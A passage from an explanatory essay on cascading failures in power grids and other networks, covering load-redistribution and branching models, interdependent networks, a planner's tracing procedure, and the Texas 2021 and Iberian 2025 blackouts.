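where a sets the spare capacity. Removing a node pushes its traffic onto other paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails, the paths change again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded. By the same formula, the three parallel lines need a to be at least 0.5.

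Motter and Lai tried this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest. Removing a random node usually did little harm. With a = 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. No cascades occurred in networks where every node had three links, even when a was as low as 0.05. On a map of the western US grid, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

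A local fault can also cause overloads far away, as in an example from *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), which applies the model to lines instead of nodes. An engineer who checked only the lines next to the fault would have missed these overloads.

Kim and Motter (2008), in *Fluctuation-driven capacity distribution in complex networks*, compared total load with total capacity in real networks. The ratio was 0.90 for major airports at peak hours, 0.73 for airline seats, 0.54 for Colorado highways, 0.29 for Texas power lines and 0.06 for a set of internet routers. In every network, the busiest parts had the smallest percentage of spare capacity. Kim and Motter infer that these systems were under pressure to prevent local overloads, but not necessarily wide cascades. The low ratio for Texas is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the busiest lines shift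 the most load when they fail.

### The branching estimate

A rougher method ignores the map and counts failures. If each failure causes m more on average, one initial failure leads to m others, those lead to m², and so on. When m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The table also shows the chance that the cascade stops at once, on the assumption that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events. The last column shows the size above which cascades quickly become very rare, using a formula from Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*.

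| m | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Size above which cascades become very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 20,000 |

As m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of faults that cause no further failures hardly changes, but the expected damage grows tenfold. An operator who judges the system by its ordinary faults would barely notice the difference. Above m = 1, a cascade can still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until no parts are left to fail or something stops it.

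Dobson and colleagues use a model of 1,000 components to show how load affects m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. A component fails when its load reaches 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load of every other component. The initial loads are spread evenly between a minimum and 1. If the minimum is 0.2, the average load is 0.6 and m is 0.5. Raising the minimum to 0.6 brings the average load to 0.8 and m to 1, because the same number of components are spread over half the range, so twice as many are within 0.0004 of failing. At an average load of 0.9, m is 2, and a small initial disturbance causes all 1,000 components to fail 80% of the time.

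Operators can estimate m from their records. If a grid had 200 initial outages and 50 more that followed from other outages, 250 outages caused 50, so m is 50/250, or 0.2. The estimate has to be very accurate near the threshold, since m = 0.95 means twice as many failures as m = 0.9. An estimate averaged over ordinary days will also be too low for a day of heavy load. In 2007, Dobson and colleagues were still developing ways to estimate m, and they cautioned that nobody had yet confirmed how well such simple models match real cascades.

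### Why a grid might stay near its limit

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues argue that economic growth and engineering push grids towards a critical load, near which cascades become much worse. Their blackout model, called OPA after the institutions that built it, works on two timescales.

Within a day, it simulates a possible cascade:

1. Some lines fail at random.
2. An optimiser finds new generator settings, cutting off customers only where it has to.
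3. Each line that became overloaded in the process fails with a fixed probability.
4. The second and third steps repeat until no more lines fail. The demand cut off is the size of the blackout.

Over the years, demand grows by a small fixed percentage. After each blackout, engineers slightly raise the limits of the lines involved, and new generating capacity is added when the margin gets too thin. A lightly loaded grid has few blackouts and so few upgrades, which lets growing demand use up its margin until blackouts become frequent and the resulting upgrades restore some of it. In one simulation, the average line settled at about 70% of its limit.

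The earlier models of delays and inventories left out this kind of drift. OPA includes it, but only because its rules make upgrades follow blackouts. Engineers also act on near misses and simulated failures, as Dobson and colleagues acknowledge. A planner who expands the grid ahead of demand could keep it away from the threshold. The 70% figure is far above the 29% that Kim and Motter measured in Texas. The two figures are different kinds of average, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the model accurately represents a real grid.

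In an experiment with OPA, Dobson and colleagues changed the rules so that overloaded lines never failed when there were fewer than ten of them, as if the control room had become better at handling small problems. Small blackouts became rarer, but with fewer blackouts to prompt upgrades, the grid settled into a new balance in which large blackouts were more common. They compare this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and fuel a huge one. The remedy is to keep upgrading lines when overloads occur, even if operators prevent a blackout.

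### The record of blackout sizes

Blackout records from several countries roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of a blackout of size S is proportional to 1/S^b. The table gives values of b that Dobson and colleagues collected.

| Record or model | Measure of size | b |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Several | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Sweden | Energy not delivered | 1.6 |
| Norway | Power lost | 1.7 |
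| New Zealand | Energy not delivered | 1.6 |
| China | Energy or power | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| OPA | Power lost | 1.6 |
| Detailed simulation of a 1,000-node grid (University of Manchester) | Energy not delivered | 1.5 |
| Branching process at m = 1 | Number of failures | 1.5 |

If b is 1.5, blackouts above a given size are only about three times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. If a blackout's cost is proportional to its size, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW would then cost society about three times as much in total as those of 100 to 1,000 MW. With b at 2, the two groups would cost the same. The costs of large blackouts may, however, grow faster than their size. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found that large blackouts in the western grid carry more total risk than medium ones. It also found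 that average blackout size varies greatly from year to year, so a few years of smaller blackouts are weak evidence of improvement.

In *Large blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found strong statistical support for the power law in data from 1984 to 2006. Large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent over that period, which is what we would expect from OPA if upgrades only keep pace with demand.

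There is much better evidence for large cascades than for the feedback that supposedly sustains them. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compared 15 years of North American blackouts with a simulated sandpile, the standard example of a system that drifts to a critical point by itself, and found similar patterns. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (Weron and Simonsen, 2005) analysed 19 years of the same record and disputed that the sandpile is a good model for blackouts. Highly optimised tolerance can also reproduce the blackout sizes without any such feedback. Dobson and colleagues say that how close real grids are to the balance in their model is an open question.

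### Two systems that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. The 2003 blackout in Italy motivated a model of such pairs, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) describe the model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Each node depends on one node in the other network and fails if that node fails. It also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. Damage to the grid therefore disables some computers in the communication network, which cuts off others. Losing these computers disables more of the grid, and the failures go back and forth until they stop or no working nodes are left.

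Suppose links are random, each node has k links on average, and a share p of the nodes survives the initial damage. The share P that still works at the end satisfies

- for a single network, P = p(1 − e^(−kP))
- for two coupled networks, P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The bracket is the chance that a surviving node can still reach the main cluster. In the coupled system, the node has to do so in both networks, so the bracket is squared. The table gives the solutions for very large networks with four links per node.

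| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing as p falls to 1/k. The coupled pair still has a share of 1.2564/k, or 31% of the nodes, working when p reaches 2.4554/k. It collapses if p falls any lower, because the equation then has no solution with P above zero.

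The collapse can take many rounds. With 40% of the nodes removed, the equations predict that the working share falls to 53%, 43% and then 39% over the first three rounds. The loss then slows to about 1.5 percentage points a round, which an operator could mistake for recovery, but it speeds up again and nothing is left working by the fifteenth round. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025) explain in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* that a cascade exactly at the threshold begins as a branching process in which each failure causes one more on average.

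Coupling also changes which networks are robust. Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random damage. In a coupled pair, a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks with hubs collapse after less damage than those with the same average number of links spread more evenly.

The model probably exaggerates the danger in most real pairs. Communication equipment often has batteries, a power station can run for a while without remote control, and an isolated town with its own generator may keep its lights on. Each of these weakens the dependence, though batteries only help until they run out. But planners should still look for the two-way dependence the model describes, such as that between gas supply and electricity in Texas in 2021.

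### What network-shape models leave out

Buldyrev's model uses only the pattern of links, and Motter and Lai's routes all flow along the shortest path. But electric current spreads over every available path, in proportions that depend on the lines' electrical properties. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this difference matters, using 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test grid.

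The researchers removed up to ten nodes at a time from the power grid and compared measures of the network's shape with the results of a simulated cascade. The simulation recalculated the flows after every failure and disconnected overloaded lines, with more heavily overloaded lines disconnected sooner. If part of the grid became isolated, the simulation balanced supply and demand there by adjusting generators, shutting some down or cutting off customers.

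One of the measures of network structure was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.477 across all simulations and 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. A planner who used this measure to pick cases for closer study would therefore miss some of the worst blackouts.

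The choice of model also changes the advice about which nodes to protect. An earlier study had used a shape-based model to argue that attacks on nodes carrying little power could do disproportionate damage, a claim that drew attention from the US government and the press. In the flow-based simulation, the average blackout was 5% after removing the ten nodes that carried the least power, 20% after removing ten random nodes, and 72% after removing the ten that carried the most. The earlier study had measured load differently, but Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting busy, well-connected substations is likely to be good value. They agree with Motter and Lai that losing heavily loaded nodes is dangerous.

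Shape-based models remain popular because they need little data. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that the most accurate flow models are often too slow for studying many possible failures in a large grid. Hines and colleagues compromise by using the simplified DC equations, so their simulation could not reproduce an overvoltage like the one in Spain in 2025.

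### When more capacity makes a network weaker

Adding capacity can also cause a cascade. Suppose 100 cars a minute reach a junction and split between two roads in proportion to the roads' capacities. Each road can carry 50 cars a minute, and the north road leads to a bridge that can also carry 50. Both roads and the bridge are at capacity, but traffic still flows.

The city then widens the north road so that it can carry 100 cars a minute. The road now attracts 67 cars a minute, more than the bridge can take. If an overloaded link shuts down completely, the bridge closes, the north road has no exit, and all 100 cars turn to the south road, which shuts down as well. Closing the new lanes before the bridge fails would prevent both shutdowns.

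Yazıcıoğlu, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2016), in *Resilience of Locally Routed Network Flows*, prove that this can happen in a wide class of networks without loops. The network must have a junction with routes to at least two places, one of which is not a final destination, and adding capacity to one route must draw flow away from the others. They also show that such failures cannot happen if each entry point has enough outgoing capacity for the flow that arrives there and every later junction has at least as much capacity going out as coming in. The widened road does not meet this condition, because it leads to a junction with a capacity of 100 coming in and 50 going out.

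Their model is more severe than reality, because a real bridge would jam and later clear. The problem also arises because drivers at the junction do not know about the bridge. A central optimiser with an accurate map would send only 50 cars north, which is an argument for using one. But if the optimiser's map still showed a wider bridge, it could make the same mistake as the drivers.

*Robust Network Routing under Cascading Failures* (Savla, Como and Dahleh, 2014) gives an example of a small disruption starting such a collapse. In a network of ten links carrying 4 units of flow, cutting one link's capacity from 1.5 to 0.95, just below its flow of 1, eventually caused all ten links to fail. Some links that failed one after another were not adjacent.

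### A tracing procedure

A planner can use these results to search for dangerous failures before they happen.

1. List what each part needs in order to work, such as power, fuel, data, control signals and staff. Mark every loop in which two systems need each other, and write down how long each could last alone.
2. Remove each part in turn and recalculate the flows with a physical model, using the heaviest load the optimiser is allowed to schedule. For the three lines, this means testing 210 MW if the optimiser may go that high, even if a typical day is 180.
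3. Remove parts in pairs. A system with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs, which would take one computer 58 days at a tenth of a second each. If that is too long, start with pairs that include a heavily loaded part or share a possible cause of failure.
4. Add the protection devices, with their actual settings and delays. At 180 MW, the three lines survive the loss of one, but not if a faulty relay disconnects a healthy line at the same moment.
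5. Add the operators' responses and the time they need. At 210 MW, cutting off 10 MW of demand after the first failure saves the other 200, provided that it happens before the next line disconnects. Test mistaken and delayed responses too.
6. Search for common causes, including shared towers, weather, fuel, software, settings and maintenance crews.

Searching for common causes can change the ranking of risks. If each of the three lines is independently out of service 1% of the time, at least two are out at once about 0.03% of the time. If two of them share a row of towers that is down 0.2% of the time, losing at least two lines at once becomes roughly seven times as likely. A list of single failures would not show this unless it included the towers.

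Daniotti, Servedio and colleagues (2023) traced how delays spread between Austrian trains in *Systemic risk approach to mitigate delay cascading in railway networks*. They listed where trains depended on the same tracks or vehicles, delayed each train in turn and ranked the trains by the total delay they passed on. Shared vehicles mattered more than shared tracks, although there were far fewer vehicle links. In a simulation of one busy line, adding three train services where they removed the worst of these links cut total delay by about 20%. The researchers had no data on how crews moved between trains, so they could not trace failures that spread through staff.

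Finally, the planner should raise the simulated load until the average cascade suddenly grows. Dobson and colleagues suggest treating that load as an operating limit, alongside the usual limits on heat and voltage. The optimiser can then include it as a constraint, which for the three lines would be a total of 200 MW. The limit has to be recalculated whenever the network changes, because an out-of-date figure would let the optimiser cross the threshold again while satisfying all its constraints.

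## Texas 2021 and Spain and Portugal 2025

Two-way dependence and protection settings belong in that procedure because each contributed to a recent power failure. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied the power stations. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, power plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

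Official investigators did not blame an optimising algorithm for either event, but their findings help to show whether conditions had moved outside the expected range, whether cost-cutting had removed the reserves, or whether nobody had required or paid for what the grid needed.

### Texas, February 2021

Severe cold and freezing rain hit Texas and neighbouring states between 8 and 20 February 2021. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint staff report, counts 1,045 generating units that stopped, ran below capacity or failed to start. For 54 hours from the morning of 15 February, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable, nearly half of its record winter demand of 69,871 MW. The 34,000 MW includes plants that were already out of service before the storm, and counts wind and solar farms only at the output expected in such weather.

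The grid's frequency fell in the early hours of 15 February because there was too little supply. ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding to prevent a collapse, according to American City and County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). Cuts in neighbouring grids brought the total to 23,418 MW, the largest controlled power cut in US history. The cuts kept the grid running but left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

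Operators normally rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long. If demand is 70,000 MW and the operator has to cut 20,000 MW, rotating the cuts across every circuit leaves each one off 29% of the time, or about seven hours a day. If half the demand is exempt because those circuits serve hospitals or belong to the automatic load-shedding scheme, each remaining circuit is off 57% of the time. If 50,000 MW is exempt, the remaining customers have no power until supply recovers. FERC and NERC found that operators had difficulty rotating the cuts and keeping them separate from the automatic scheme.

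#### The loop between gas and electricity

Many Texas power stations burn gas, and the gas industry needs electricity to produce and process it. Gas production began to fall in the week before the worst outages, starting at the wellheads. Load shedding then also cut power to gas facilities that the power stations depended on.

The branching estimate shows how such a loop adds to a shortage. Suppose each 100 MW of load shedding stops the gas supply to 20 MW of generation. The operator then has to cut another 20 MW, which shuts down another 4 MW of generation, and so on. A shortage of 100 MW then requires 125 MW of cuts in total. If each 100 MW of load shedding stopped the gas supply to 50 MW of generation, the total would be 200 MW.

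An operator can break this loop with little effort by keeping gas facilities off the list of circuits to cut, if someone has identified them beforehand. That would not have prevented the original shortage. Wells and power stations were freezing before the large power cuts began, so the loop made an existing emergency worse.

#### Cold that planners had seen before

The storm was extreme, but it was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had put the region's grid at risk, and weather forecasts had given grid operators early warning. The scale was new, with unplanned outages more than four times as large as in the 2011 freeze (65,622 MW against 14,702 MW).

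The plants' design limits are stronger evidence against distribution shift as the main explanation. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the regulators' finding that 81% of freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures above the unit's stated design temperature, so most happened in cold the units were supposed to withstand. However, a stated design temperature may not allow for ice or wind, so it is only a rough guide to what a plant can survive.

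Spare capacity would have helped only if it could run in the same weather. Suppose a grid needs six of its ten equal plants, and each plant is unavailable 10% of the time. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least five plants are out at once is about 0.16%. If half of each plant's outages come from freezes that stop all ten, that chance is at least 5%, about 30 times as high. Adding more plants with the same weakness does little to reduce the risk. This is a common-cause failure, and the remedy is to protect the plants from the cold or add a power source that the cold does not affect.

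Too few Texas plant owners had protected their plants against the cold. More than 20 power plants had no plan for winter weather, although existing standards recommended one. The regulators proposed making winter preparation compulsory for both power plants and gas facilities.

High power prices during a shortage may not be enough to make gas plants and gas producers protect their equipment from the cold, because each depends on the other. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to protect a 100 MW gas plant, and a freeze comes once in ten years. If the plant can run for 50 hours during the freeze and earn $3,000 per megawatt-hour above its costs, it makes $15 million, or an average of $1.5 million a year, which more than covers the protection. But if there is only an even chance that gas will reach the plant, the average gain falls to $750,000 and the owner is better off doing nothing. A gas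 producer has a similar reason to hesitate if a power cut could stop its equipment anyway. Each would invest if it could rely on the other, so a rule that requires both to invest can work better than high prices.

The Texas failure is therefore best described as a gap in the requirements on power plant and gas companies, which left the grid's reserves exposed to a common cause of failure. Better dispatch could have made little difference. In December 2025, ERCOT began choosing energy and reserves together, which helps it use the available plants more efficiently but cannot make a frozen plant available.

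### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power at 12:33 p.m. on a mild, sunny Monday, although there was no shortage of generation. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel to investigate the blackout. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and experts from two unaffected grid operators led it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage. The panel found no single root cause and did not assign legal responsibility.

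#### Why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage

Reactive power does no useful work, but it is the main means of controlling voltage on a high-voltage grid. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar).

A long power line supplies reactive power whenever it is switched on and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current it carries. Suppose a line supplies 60 Mvar and, when it carries 600 MW, also absorbs 60 Mvar, so the two cancel out. If the flow halves to 300 MW, the line absorbs only 15 Mvar, and the other 45 Mvar push up the voltage. The reactive power it supplies also grows with the square of the voltage, so a 5% rise in voltage increases that supply by about 10%.

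This is the reverse of an overload. Something else on the grid has to absorb the surplus from a lightly loaded line. Spain had three main ways to do so:

- Conventional plants, such as gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric stations, had to adjust the reactive power they absorbed as the voltage changed.
- Wind and solar farms operated at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
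- Shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid, absorbed reactive power when operators switched them on by hand.

A fixed power factor can make a voltage problem worse. Suppose a solar farm absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it produces. If it cuts its output from 300 MW to 200 MW because the price of electricity has fallen, it absorbs 20 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high. If it disconnects while producing 300 MW, the grid loses all 60 Mvar of absorption.

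#### The half hour before the blackout

Two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid, began at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to calm them. They connected more lines in Spain, which spread the flow more thinly, and reduced Spain's exports. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, reports that exports were cut by 1,300 MW to France and 545 MW to Portugal. Operators also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The procedure stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

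Spain then had to generate less, and the method of choosing which plants to turn down added to the problem. According to Red Eléctrica, the balancing process treated the whole country as a single point and accepted the cheapest offers, which came mainly from solar farms in the south. Reducing their output lightened the load on many of the long lines towards France and reduced the reactive power the farms absorbed.

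Suppose cutting 100 MW costs €500 at a southern solar farm and €600 at a northern plant. If both cuts have the same effect on the grid, the southern one is the better choice. If the southern cut also removes 20 Mvar of reactive power absorption and reduces the load on hundreds of kilometres of line, the €100 saving may not be worthwhile, but a selection based only on price cannot account for this. Selecting cuts by price alone is the clearest case in either blackout of an objective that left out something the grid needed.

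#### From the first trip to the collapse

At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below 420 kV and the oscillations had stopped. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, and local networks drew about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels had disconnected. The table combines ENTSO-E's final figures with the more detailed timings in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

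| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
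| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW. If all these plants had absorbed reactive power at the rate of the solar farm in the example, losing them would have removed about 400 Mvar of absorption, equal to the surplus from nine of the half-loaded lines. The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large loss.

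The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, well within Spain's limits. The voltage was too high on its other side, which normally runs at 220 kV. A transformer can adjust the ratio between the voltages on its two sides, but this takes time, so a fast rise on one side can push the other over its limit. Two railway transformers had also disconnected shortly after 11:00 that morning, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places. Red Eléctrica describes this in hindsight as a possible prelude to the later failures.

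The order and causes of some events remain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as acknowledging that it could not determine why some plants disconnected because their fault records were missing. Some clocks were also not synchronised closely enough to establish the exact order of events.

#### Almost no room between normal and disconnected

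Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV. Spanish rules occasionally allowed up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which a plant could legally disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. Some plants had less margin because their protection settings were lower than the rules allowed, or because they disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass.

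Suppose the grid is at 429 kV and five plants are set to disconnect at 431, 433, 435, 437 and 439 kV. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. A disturbance that adds 1 kV disconnects no plants, but one that adds 2 kV disconnects the first, which raises the voltage to the second plant's setting, and so on until all five have disconnected and the voltage is 441 kV. If all five were set to disconnect at 440 kV, the 2 kV disturbance would raise the voltage to 431 kV and disconnect none of them. Keeping the original settings but running the grid at 419 kV would also prevent the cascade, because the voltage would stay 10 kV below the first plant's setting.

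The overvoltage in Spain was also too short to count as an incident under the official European classification, which requires it to last 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report, records that voltage exceeded 110% of its normal value for 16 seconds.

#### Reserves that arrived too late

At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators could not switch on the rest in time because each reactor required a decision and a manual command. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that had already affected voltage that morning.

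Red Eléctrica had also asked for another gas-fired plant in Andalusia after the second oscillation. It needed an hour and a half to start and would have reached its minimum output at 14:00. Like the cold oil plant in the dispatch example, it was nominally available but could not start soon enough to help.

The day before the blackout, operators' studies identified ten generators needed to support the voltage, according to EPRI Journal (2025). One unit in Andalusia became unavailable that evening. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, explains that Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then concluded from security assessments in the morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. The number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of 2025 up to that point, according to EPRI.

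The plants that were running also did less to regulate reactive power than planners had assumed. Spanish rules required each conventional plant to match its reference for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large ones did not. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants paid no penalty for failing to comply. Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledges that it assumed in its daily calculations that every plant would meet its obligations.

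A reserve can look larger than it is when plants absorb less reactive power than they should. If ten plants should each absorb 100 Mvar, the planned reserve is 1,000 Mvar. If each absorbs only 70 Mvar, the actual reserve is 700 Mvar, and the operator would need 15 plants to reach the planned amount. Testing the plants and paying them for what they deliver could correct the error more cheaply than running five more.

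Wind and solar farms could also have helped. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, points out that they could control voltage but the rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

#### Why load shedding failed

Load shedding kept the Texas grid from collapsing because the problem there was that demand exceeded supply. Iberia's automatic load-shedding scheme was built for the same kind of emergency and responded to falling frequency. The frequency began to fall only after the three large losses of generation, when the voltage was already out of control.

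Cutting off customers then helped balance supply and demand but made the voltage problem worse, because it reduced the load on the lines and disconnected equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. The sudden loss of data centres in Virginia had raised voltage in a similar way. The panel confirmed that the scheme worked as designed and recommended new defences that respond to fast changes in voltage.

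### Did the grid meet the N-1 rule?

The planning studies found no breach of the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Regional coordination centres judged the Iberian grid secure before the blackout, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica (2026) says the final report confirmed that every security analysis met the required standards. It adds that generators disconnected incorrectly at least nine times, an "N-9" event far beyond what the rule covers.

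The plants disconnected within seconds of each other because they all faced the same rising voltage, and each loss raised it further, so the nine losses were not independent failures. A rule that considers one failure at a time protects against such an event only if the simulations used to apply it include the failures that the first one causes. A simulation that assumes that every plant has correct protection settings and provides full voltage support would miss them.

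Voltage was already rising before the Granada transformer disconnected, and some plants might have disconnected even if it had stayed connected, so the blackout can't be attributed to the loss of the transformer alone. Still, the case is strong evidence that a grid can pass an N-1 study while a few wrong assumptions hide the risk of a cascade.

EPRI is less confident about the state of the grid that morning. It reports voltages in the emergency range at several places and says it is unclear whether Spain had the minimum number of conventional generators that its own network plan required. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with an interest in the dispute, paid for EPRI's review, and Red Eléctrica has an equally strong interest in stressing compliance. Part of the disagreement is over which voltage limits apply, since 425 kV is too high under the usual European range but acceptable under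 Spain's.

### Renewables and inertia

Solar power supplied about 60% of Spain's electricity that morning (Agora Energiewende, 2026), so many people blamed renewables. One argument concerned inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows changes in frequency and gives other equipment time to respond. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so they normally provide no inertia.

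The panel tested this explanation in simulations and found that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia. Inertia slows changes in frequency, but it does not absorb reactive power or stop a plant from disconnecting at high voltage. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

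That answer correctly describes what solar technology can do, but it oversimplifies what happened that day. The solar farms ran at a fixed power factor, which amplified the rise in voltage, and many of them disconnected. The first oscillation came from power electronics in southern Spain, and Red Eléctrica traced it to a single solar plant. Cheap solar power also left less room in the market for the conventional plants that had to control voltage. Running more of those plants would probably have helped by absorbing reactive power and damping the oscillations, rather than by adding inertia. Solar farms with different settings could have done much of this too.

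The companies involved disagree about who should have provided more voltage control. The utilities' association aelēc commissioned a report that blames Red Eléctrica for keeping too little in reserve, according to Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025). Red Eléctrica replies that simulations by independent members of the panel show the blackout would not have happened if conventional plants had absorbed the required reactive power. Both can be right, because either more plants or better performance by the plants already running could have provided enough voltage control. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the Spanish government's investigation blamed both the power plants and the grid operator's planning.

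### Had optimisation removed the slack?

Texas is weak evidence that central optimisation removes slack. Companies had not bought protection against the cold for their equipment, and regulators had not required it after previous freezes. The companies may have saved money this way, but no central optimiser decided that they should. Texas is better evidence that a system can lack slack without anyone having calculated that it should.

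Spain offers more support for the claim. Cheap solar power displaced conventional plants from the market schedule, and the operator kept only as many of those plants as it had calculated it needed for voltage control. The balancing process then selected the cheapest reductions without accounting for their effect on voltage. EPRI lists "market-driven dispatch patterns" among the causes, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) concludes that market mechanisms must stay aligned with the grid's physical limits.

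Optimisation by individual plant owners may also have contributed. Solar plants can change their output within seconds when prices change, which Red Eléctrica describes as good for the "economic optimisation of individual generating plants" but not necessarily for the grid. If 20 farms of 50 MW all shut off in response to the same price, the grid loses 1,000 MW almost immediately, although each owner has made only a small adjustment. Spain needed more coordination in this respect, because a central plan that spread the change over ten minutes would give other equipment time to respond.

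However, much of the slack remained. More than 40% of the reactor capacity was unused, and wind and solar farms had voltage controls that the rules did not require them to use. This equipment did not help because it was too slow to switch on, had the wrong settings or was not required to respond. A gap in requirements is therefore a better explanation than a simple shortage of reserves, though the price-only balancing process contributed.

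The panel's proposed repairs fit this explanation. They include automatic switching for reactors, voltage control by renewable plants, checks on protection settings and a return to the usual European voltage limit of 420 kV. The first three mostly make better use of existing equipment. The lower limit could cost more, because on some days Spain may have to run extra plants or install new equipment to stay below it. It would also widen the margin between the limit and the voltage at which plants may disconnect, from at most 5 kV to at least 15 kV. That margin would remain even on days when another part of the plan turned out to be wrong.

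## Recovering a schedule after it has broken down

A wider margin makes a breakdown less likely, but no margin covers every case, so operators also need a way to restore normal service. Grid operators reconnect the grid one part at a time after a blackout. An airline whose schedule has collapsed has to locate thousands of crew members and match them with aircraft again.

### Why repair is harder than planning

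Someone building next month's timetable knows where every crew will start and can let the solver run overnight, but someone repairing today's may not know where the crews are, and the crews keep moving while the solver runs. There may also be far more broken assignments than the software's designers expected.

Suppose a solver takes 40 minutes to reassign an airline's crews, and the crews' positions change every 20 minutes. A run that starts at noon uses the positions at noon, which have changed twice by the time the plan arrives at 12:40. The plan may assign a flight from Denver to Dallas to a crew that has already reached its legal limit on working hours and left for a hotel. The next run starts from the positions at 12:40, and its plan will be just as out of date when it arrives at 1:20.

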